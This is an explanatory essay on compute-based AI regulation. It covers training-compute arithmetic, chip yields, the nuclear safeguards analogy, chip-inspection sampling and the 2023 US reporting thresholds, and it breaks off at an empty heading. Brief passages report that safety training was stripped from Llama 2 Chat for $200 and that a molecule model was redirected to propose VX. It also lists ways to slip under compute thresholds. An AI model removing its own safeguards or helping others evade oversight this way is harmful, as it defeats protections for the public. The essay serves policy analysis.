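# Regulating AI Development on Ordinary Hardware: Why Compute-Based Controls Are Hard to Enforce

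## What compute is and how much of it ordinary hardware supplies

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023 the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models deserve official attention, placing extra duties on developers whose training runs pass a stated number of operations. The broader approach, which researchers call compute governance, also includes export controls on chips and proposed treaties under which states would declare their computing hardware to inspectors. It suits very large training runs, because these need thousands of scarce chips in buildings that are hard to hide. It suits ordinary hardware much less well, which here means anything a person or small firm can buy or rent without attracting notice, from one gaming card to a few data-centre servers.

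### Counting a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as repeatedly running a large amount of data through the model and adjusting its parameters in response. For a language model, the data is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the adjustments make the model better at predicting the next token. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model, a step called inference, without repeating the training.

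Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can do each second. People often confuse the two. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

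For most language models a short formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. The forward pass produces the prediction. For each token, it multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

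The Olmo 3 model, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 with its data and training records, is a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its initial stage. That stage therefore took about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula is rough because it leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others in the text. That computation grows with the length of the text. For a model of 8 billion parameters reading 8,192 tokens at a time, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a fuller count of 57.9 billion FLOP per token, compared with about 48 billion from the short formula. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attention accounts for only about 2% of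 the total, and the developers ignore it. They also count only the parameters active on each token, because some models use just a fraction of their parameters at a time. An error of a fifth is small compared with the tenfold gaps between the thresholds under discussion, though it could matter a good deal to a developer just under one of them.

### What the chips supply

The same total can come from the hardware side:

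training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised top speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest waiting for data or for each other. The European Commission (2025) sets out both methods in the annex to its guidelines for AI developers. One official example, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP under the formula. Another model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 and comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their top speed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that both methods have limits, including difficulty with complex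 architectures, and saw a need for a standard procedure.

Calculations like this usually use NVIDIA's H100 chip as the reference. NVIDIA lists its speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, 989 teraFLOP/s, or about 10^15 FLOP/s.

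The share of this speed that developers actually get varies widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% utilisation on H100s. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which adapted small models to Turkish legal text on as many as 400 H100s, reports a median of around 20%. Beam's training reached 21% on a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, or 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. Olmo 3's initial stage took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and then 35 days on 1,024, about 111 chip-years including crashes. Dividing the 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP by what those chips could have done at full speed gives 30%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets a target of more than 40%. Assuming 40% is therefore reasonable for a competent team and somewhat high for others.

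On that assumption, one H100 running for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) yields roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and sixteen yield about 2 × 10^23. If utilisation were between 20% and 56%, the sixteen would yield between 1 × 10^23 and 2.8 × 10^23. Sixteen H100s fill two standard eight-chip servers, and one proposed treaty would require registration from about that size upwards.

Gaming cards are slower at training than their advertised speeds suggest. Nvidia's RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. Nvidia's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, but that speed applies to 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Nvidia's full specification gives 209.5 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit training arithmetic without sparsity. At 40% utilisation, the card supplies about 2.6 × 10^21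 FLOP a year, a fifth of what an H100 supplies.

Even this is probably generous when the work needs more than one card. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and training needs more memory on top of that. Someone training such a model on gaming cards would have to split it among several of them, and gaming chips have slower connections to one another than data-centre chips of similar power, according to an early essay on chip regulation in the magazine Asterisk.

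The table turns these yields into the hardware needed for four sizes of training run.

| Training compute | H100-years | RTX 5090-years | Time on 16 H100s | Rent for H100s at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 8 | 38 | 6 months | $140,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 380 | 5 years | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 3,800 | 50 years | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 38,000 | 500 years | $140 million |

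*Own arithmetic, at 40% utilisation throughout. The hourly price is the one that Ettinger and colleagues use for Olmo 3.*

Eight H100-years can mean eight chips for a year or about a hundred for a month. The table's rents are lower bounds in practice. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million, about twice the table's figure for a run of its size, because they count the rent of a 1,024-chip cluster for the whole 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model.

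The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the US reporting threshold set in 2023 was 10^26. Sixteen H100s would take half a century to reach the EU threshold. But a small company can afford a run of 10^23 FLOP, and as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

### Why governments regulate chips

Compute is a candidate for regulation partly because it tracks ability. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, a regularity known as a scaling law, and developers have used more of it accordingly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins,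 and an outside party such as a cloud company can check it. They also call compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, and would use it only as a first filter, basing later decisions on tests of the model itself.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is unusually concentrated. Large clusters are detectable because they consume megawatts and fill industrial buildings. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at once. Published datasets and algorithms, by contrast, spread easily. The American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips also have known speeds, so an inspector can calculate total computing power by counting them.

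The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. These shares date from 2020 to 2023. The Asterisk essay counted fewer than two dozen plants able to produce advanced AI chips. It also noted that manufacturers already mark each chip with a number that is hard to remove, and a registry could use these numbers.

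Small amounts of compute are harder to detect than large amounts, and harder to keep from people. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. At that rate, sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a small commercial building. One RTX 5090 draws at most 575 watts, less than a toaster. A cloud company can turn away a customer who wants ten thousand chips, but nobody vets the buyer of a gaming card, and the 2022 American export controls made exceptions for consumer-grade chips.

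The other two properties apply better to ordinary hardware, but they are of limited help to regulators. TSMC also manufactures the RTX 5090's processor, so a government with influence over TSMC could limit how many of these cards exist, but it still would not know who owns the ones already sold. Anyone can calculate how much compute a card can supply in a year, but that figure does not help a regulator who does not know the card is being used for training. Regulators have trouble verifying even the largest-scale development. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the American, European and British arrangements all rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

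Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from control, to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules confined to them would leave nearly everyone unaffected. They concede that such rules could not reliably control the hardware needed to create or run a few copies of a low-compute model, and say that governments will need other policies for those models.

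### Four uses of ordinary hardware

People can train a small model from scratch on hardware of this size. Training the Commission's example, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, would take sixteen H100s about four and a half months. A small general-purpose model will be far behind the leading ones, but a specialised model can still perform well in its own field. Sastry and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

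They can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further so that it behaves differently or handles a particular task. Heim and Koessler estimate that this usually takes around 1% of the original training compute. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. One per cent of Olmo 3's total is about 10^22 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in less than a year. Some changes take far less compute. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one graphics processor and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

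Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. The formula from the start of this section gives the compute used to train the smaller model, which may be modest. It omits the compute used to train the stronger model, possibly by someone else, years earlier and in another country. Ansari lists distillation, fine-tuning and splitting runs across reporting boundaries as ways around a compute threshold, and says no government has an independent technical means of ruling them out.

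Running a finished model, or inference, takes the least compute because it needs only the forward pass, about two FLOP per parameter for each token. Generating a thousand tokens with Olmo 3 takes about 6.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training the model took about 16 billion times as much. Memory is often a tighter limit than compute, but developers can shrink models to fit, and by 2023 the image generator Stable Diffusion could run, slowly, on a phone. A household still cannot run the largest models. Sastry and colleagues guessed that one copy might need a few dozen chips, and serving the public takes thousands. A regulator therefore has some chance of noticing a popular service but very little chance of noticing a private copy.

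Only someone who trains a model from scratch has to supply all the compute that goes into it. Fine-tuning, distillation and inference use a model that someone has already trained, and if its weights are public, later users don't need the original developer's permission or chips. A government therefore has to work out which of these four activities it can control by counting compute, and what it would have to inspect to control the others.

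## Nuclear safeguards and the control of uranium and plutonium

Researchers who want to control AI through its chips often take nuclear safeguards as their model. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency inspect their nuclear material. The system depends on the physical fact that a nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make.

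### From ore to weapons material

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different atomic weights. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a bomb. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Mills extract uranium from ore as a powder called yellowcake. Chemical plants convert the powder to uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when heated, and enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 in the gas. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched, and weapons designers prefer around 90%.

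Reactors produce plutonium when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Spent fuel is so radioactive that workers need thick shielding to handle it.

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. A skilled designer can use somewhat less (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium), but no improvement in design has reduced the amount needed to a few grams.

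A mass balance shows how much natural uranium one significant quantity takes. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment means about 28 kilograms of uranium in all. If the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, then:

feed = product × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.0071 − 0.003) ≈ 28 × 219 ≈ 6,100 kilograms

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a typical level for civilian reactor fuel, a plant has to remove roughly 825 of the other atoms. Reaching 20% means removing another 140, and reaching 90%, which is weapons grade, only 27 more. Measured in separative work, the industry's unit of enrichment effort, a plant has done about 60% of the work when it reaches 4%, about 90% at 20% and more than 97% at 60%. A state with a stock of civilian reactor fuel is therefore much closer to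 a bomb than it would seem from the percentages, and the IAEA watches civilian enrichment plants closely for this reason.

### How inspectors keep count

Each state declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it, and inspectors check the declaration as auditors would check a company's stock. For each area of a plant, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

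Suppose a plutonium fuel plant starts the year with 400 kilograms, receives 600 and ships 590, so it should have 410 left. If inspectors measure 407.5, then 2.5 kilograms are unaccounted for. This gap could arise without theft, because scales and chemical tests are imprecise and some material sticks inside pipes. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, a gap of 2.5 is within the normal range, while a missing significant quantity (8 kilograms of plutonium) would be a gap of four standard deviations.

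Material accounting works less well as plants get bigger. A 1% error at a reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can't rely on an annual balance there, so they take stock more often and add other methods. They seal containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and leave cameras running between visits. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, where a single particle can reveal how far someone enriched uranium in that room. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, stress that weapons materials have unique signatures, so even tiny traces can expose secret work.

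The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to its report on Iran (IAEA, 2025). In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. A full stocktaking at a large facility can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks.

States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks. The original version suspended even the state's duty to send the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify anything there. The IAEA has found that this significantly affects its ability to reach a credible conclusion about these states. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency reached conclusions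 for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards that year, and that the other 15 still had the original protocol. A government that exempts small clusters from an AI rule faces a similar problem, since it has to take the owner's word that the cluster is small.

### Where safeguards have failed

Safeguards have a good record at declared sites. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no case, in a wide range of sources, of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons. A diversion could still have gone undetected. The known failures happened at sites that states had not declared.

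Iraq was the most serious case. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After invading Kuwait in 1990, the government also planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor. It dropped the plan only because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. The IAEA uncovered the programme after the war, using special powers from the United Nations Security Council. Member states responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which signatories declare more of their nuclear activity and give inspectors wider access.

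Even with wider access, inspectors need to know where to look. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, Syria, North Korea and Iran. In the last three, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence services. It heard about Syria's secret reactor only after Israel had bombed it. Almost all of this evidence concerns states without an Additional Protocol in force, so it may understate what the agency can find under the newer rules. Still, it suggests that accounting and routine inspection mostly safeguard known sites, and that finding unknown ones requires intelligence work and satellite imagery.

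The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan showed that nuclear technology could spread widely without any state diverting declared material. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his suppliers later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003, American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya, which had also bought a bomb design, gave up its programme that year without a working enrichment plant. It had the drawings and many of the parts but lacked the skilled people and precision manufacturing needed to make thousands of centrifuges run together.

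In North Korea, enforcement failed more than detection did. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found from samples that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused them further access, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments could not agree on a response that would stop it.

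Iran has strained the system for over twenty years. The IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations were part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and it cannot tell whether the related material is still outside safeguards. Iran's declared stock then became a problem too. When Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, by the agency's estimate. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

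Inspectors had counted this uranium carefully for years, but within weeks of the attacks they could not say where it was. On 30 July, with the one-month goal already past, the agency wrote to Iran that verification of the stock was overdue. The two sides agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and Iran then admitted inspectors to almost all of the undamaged facilities. But on 19 November the Director General told the agency's board that Iran had still not sent the required report on the damaged facilities and their material (IAEA, 2025).

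### Smaller plants that are harder to find

Enrichment has also become easier to hide. The United States enriched much of its Cold War uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride through thousands of porous barriers. The plants were enormous and used around 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit of separative work. A gas centrifuge spins the gas in a cylinder so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Modern centrifuges need about 50 kilowatt-hours for the same work.

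Making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units. Doing this over a year draws an average of roughly 1.5 megawatts by diffusion and 31 kilowatts by centrifuge, before cooling and other loads. The centrifuge figure is not far above the 20 kilowatts that sixteen H100s draw. Satellites and power bills may therefore reveal little about a small centrifuge plant, and Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow.

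Laser enrichment could be even easier to hide than centrifuge enrichment. A laser tuned to a precise wavelength excites uranium-235 but leaves uranium-238 mostly unaffected, which lets operators separate the two. In 2000, South Korean scientists used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium without declaring it, some of it to 77%. This was far too little for a weapon, but the work took place in an ordinary research laboratory, and the IAEA learned of it only when the government reported it in 2004. American regulators licensed a commercial laser plant in 2012, which nobody built. Opponents of the licence feared that the technology would help states enrich uranium in secret. No state is known to have made weapons material with lasers, so this fear remains untested at scale.

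Nuclear control has survived these changes partly because a smaller plant still needs uranium. Centrifuges and lasers reduce the space and electricity needed to enrich uranium for a bomb, but the builder still has to obtain around six tonnes of natural uranium, or a smaller amount that is already enriched, and enrichment still leaves particles for inspectors to find. A smaller training run has no equivalent material to track, because the chips, electricity and data it needs are all in general use.

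### Comparing compute with uranium

Sastry and colleagues (2024) compared compute to uranium and AI training to enrichment, because both processes are long and expensive and turn an input with many uses into something potentially dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a policy on this comparison and proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that names each chip's recipient, owners would report resales and moves, and officials would confirm the destruction of obsolete chips. The main aim is to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

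*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions modelled on the nuclear ones. An international AI agency would set standards for the largest training runs and monitor compliance, and members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to states that did not comply. Belfield also co-authored Sastry's paper, so the two papers are not independent support for the analogy.

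The analogy is strongest on scarcity, at least for the newest chips. Belfield points out that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. Klyman and Piliero, who criticize the analogy, accept in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that this scarcity may not last, because smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. Belfield replies that stockpiled chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cut off from new ones falls behind. This is a good argument about the most advanced models, but it doesn't apply to small training runs, for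 which old chips are good enough.

Chips are also more like centrifuges than uranium, because they do the processing and are not used up by it. The same chip can render a film one week and train a model the next, so an inspector who finds it in the right place still does not know what it has been used for.

Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. A border guard with a detector may notice plutonium in a lorry, though shielding can defeat the detector and highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation. Training a forbidden model on a chip also leaves nothing like the particles that nuclear inspectors collect on cotton cloths. Belfield and Baker propose compensating for this with chips that carry unique identifiers and can help prove how their owners have used them. Engineers could build these features into new data-centre chips, but the features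 would take far longer to reach the gaming cards that people already own.

Klyman and Piliero mainly argue that civilian and weapons uses are easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. Power reactors do not need bomb-grade uranium, so a government can sell another country reactors and fuel while asking it not to enrich. A model that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent, and no setting allows the first use while preventing the second. But they overstate how separate the nuclear uses are. France recycles plutonium in civilian power reactors, and Iran enriched uranium to 60% in plants it had declared to the IAEA as peaceful. Inspectors can still measure how enriched uranium is. Nobody has found a measurement of a chip, or of a training run in progress, that would show whether the finished model will be used for harm.

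Nuclear material also has few holders, nearly all of them governments or heavily regulated companies. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Belfield proposes regulating only the five or ten largest companies, which is manageable, but the same approach would be unworkable for owners of gaming cards. Belfield, like Sastry and colleagues, would mostly leave those owners alone.

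The nuclear analogy is weakest when it comes to copying. A state that has made one bomb's worth of plutonium has to repeat nearly all the work to make a second, whereas anyone can copy a published model's weights with almost no effort. Knowledge of bomb design has spread without doing comparable damage, as Libya's experience suggests, because the holder still needs the material. Sastry and colleagues concede that weights are easy to copy, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, lists this among the limits of the comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect the weights of the most dangerous models separately, with tighter security at AI companies. That might work for weights that have never leaked, but it would not recover those already published.

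The last difference is that no amount of compute marks the step from harmless to dangerous. Critical mass depends on the properties of uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA has been able to use the same significant quantities for decades. A state with 2 kilograms of plutonium, a quarter of the significant quantity, does not have a bomb. AI Frontiers makes the related point that strategic value jumps when a country gets its first nuclear weapon but rises gradually as its AI improves. As algorithms improve, a regulator has to keep lowering the compute threshold to catch the same ability, and each reduction brings in more people with more ordinary hardware.

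Belfield acknowledges that the proposals assume leading models will keep needing more compute, and writes that they would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training (one run spread over machines in several places) advanced. Belfield replies to critics who call AI intangible software that the finished model is intangible, but training at the frontier takes huge amounts of equipment and energy. Afina and Lewis think AI would be difficult or impossible to contain as it spreads, especially with open-source models. Both views can be right, because Belfield is discussing only the largest training runs. Afina and Lewis would rather have regulators approve AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

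Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and concluded that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides terms for discussing rivalry and deterrence. It also offers warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. And it makes ambitious ideas respectable, because governments once seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. These are fair reasons to use the analogy as a way of thinking, but Hatz selected works that already drew lessons from a nuclear case, so their number is little evidence of whether nuclear-style controls would work on chips. The practical details of inspection matter more to that question, and some of them can be calculated.

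### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Baker estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to catch a serious violation of an AI treaty. The method assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from a complete list, and that they recognise a violating chip when they examine it. If M chips out of N are in violation, one random check misses them with probability 1 − M/N, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − M/N)^n. For a 90% chance of catching at least one, that probability has to fall to 0.1:

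n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − M/N) ≈ 2.3 × N/M

The number of checks depends on the ratio of all chips to violating chips. Baker assumed a future world with 2.5 billion AI chips and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. The table adds a violation that uses 16 chips, and a second column for today's stock of roughly 20 million AI chips.

| Chips in the violation | Checks a year with 2.5 billion chips | Checks a year with 20 million chips |
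|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 58,000 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 580,000 | 4,600 |
| 16 | 360 million | 2.9 million |

*The first two figures in the middle column are Baker's. The others are own arithmetic with the same formula, assuming random sampling.*

Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine around 140,000 items a year during stocktaking and check another 25,000 seals. Catching a 10,000-chip violation in today's stock of chips would take about 3% of that effort. Catching a 16-chip violation would take seventeen times that effort today, and more than two thousand times in Baker's larger scenario.

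These figures are slightly too high for the smallest violations, because the formula allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice. Without repeats, they would need to examine about 13% of all chips, or 2.7 million of today's 20 million. They could also check whole servers of eight chips each. But sixteen chips fill only two such servers, so if every chip sat in a server of that size, inspectors would still have to open about 1.7 million of the world's 2.5 million servers.

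The run might also end before inspectors check the chips. Sixteen H100s can finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in about six months. Unless the chips keep a reliable record of past work, inspectors would have to complete the whole sample twice a year to have the same chance of catching the run in progress. That would double the number of checks from 2.9 million to 5.8 million.

Inspections also interrupt work. Baker conservatively assumes that examining one chip puts a hundred out of use for a day. If inspections are meant to detect violations involving 10,000 chips, they would take up about 0.006% of the world's AI computing time, whatever the total number of chips. An operator might accept that loss as routine. If they are meant to detect violations involving only 16 chips, the loss rises to almost 4%, or about two weeks of computing a year for everyone, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

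Baker calls these calculations extremely rough and meant them only for industrial-scale AI development. They are encouraging for that purpose, and a tenfold error would not change the conclusion. Baker argues that inspecting large data centres could be about as manageable as nuclear inspection if researchers first develop secure ways to check chips and governments set up a limited system that they can later expand. The estimate also depends on people being unable to use ordinary commercial chips to evade the rules, and Baker notes that letting individuals keep such chips might require further measures.

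In practice, inspectors would look first at suspicious buyers and act on tips, as the IAEA does, rather than choose entirely at random. A good tip could replace millions of checks. A more basic limit of random sampling is that it can only find chips on the list. No number of random checks would find someone who trains a model on gaming cards or unregistered old servers.

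## American reporting rules from the 2023 executive order to the state laws

Inspectors can only sample chips that appear on a list. The United States first tried to compile such a list in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supply, to make companies report their largest training runs and computing clusters, but it did not ban any runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York have since passed laws that keep its main threshold of 10^26 operations.

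### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) covered "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company developing one, or planning to, had to report its training activities, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

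The order set temporary technical conditions for reporting until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The reporting rules covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. They covered a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

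The number of chips in such a cluster depends on how many bits they use for each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for part of their training, so the count falls to about 51,000. Nvidia's advertised 8-bit speed assumes sparsity, which doubles the speed again and lowers the count to about 25,000. The order did not specify which speed to use. At the per-chip power draw of the Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe, 50,000 to 100,000 H100s would need roughly 60 to 125 megawatts, not counting cooling.

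A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold could perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days, if every chip ran at full speed. At 40% utilisation it would take 29 days. At the same utilisation, it would take 58 days if the owner measured the cluster by its 8-bit speed but trained with 16-bit numbers.

Much smaller clusters could therefore also reach the model threshold. Twenty thousand H100s, a fifth of the cluster threshold when counted in 16-bit operations, would take about five months. The developer would have to report the run, but the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster, so officials would have no separate record to compare with the developer's figures. Sixteen H100s have about one six-thousandth of the speed at which a cluster had to be reported.

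### The lower line for biological models

The order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, its only attempt to cover models that need little compute. These models are trained on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. They learn which sequences are likely to work in a living thing, and the fear was that someone could use one to design a more dangerous virus or toxin. Renting the hardware for a training run of this size costs only around $140,000, so a small company or university laboratory could afford to reach the threshold.

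A few biological models have crossed the threshold. The Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University trained xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10^23 operations. The American company EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10^24 operations for ESM3, the 98-billion-parameter protein model it announced in June 2024. The Arc Institute in California trained Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the order lapsed.

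Many useful biological models are far smaller. The first Evo had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA. Its training took roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about what one H100 supplies in a year. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used fine-tuned versions of Evo and Evo 2 to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, but the experiment suggests that a biological model does not need close to 10^23 operations of training to produce something that works. Specialised models can be small because they learn only one kind of data.

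The wording left other gaps. The threshold applied to models trained "primarily" on sequence data, but section 4.2 did not define "primarily". AlphaFold 2, for example, learned from the three-dimensional shapes of proteins as well as their sequences, though its training took fewer than 10^23 operations and so fell below the threshold regardless. Models that design small molecules use neither kind of data. In 2022, researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported that they had set such a model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The company would not have had to report the model under either of the order's model thresholds, although making a molecule is much harder than designing it.

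The order was also inconsistent. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model required broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and usefulness across a wide range of contexts. A specialised biological model might meet none of these conditions, even though the temporary threshold covered "any model" of its type above 10^23 operations. The Commerce Department never had to resolve this in a final rule.

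### The Commerce Department's two proposals

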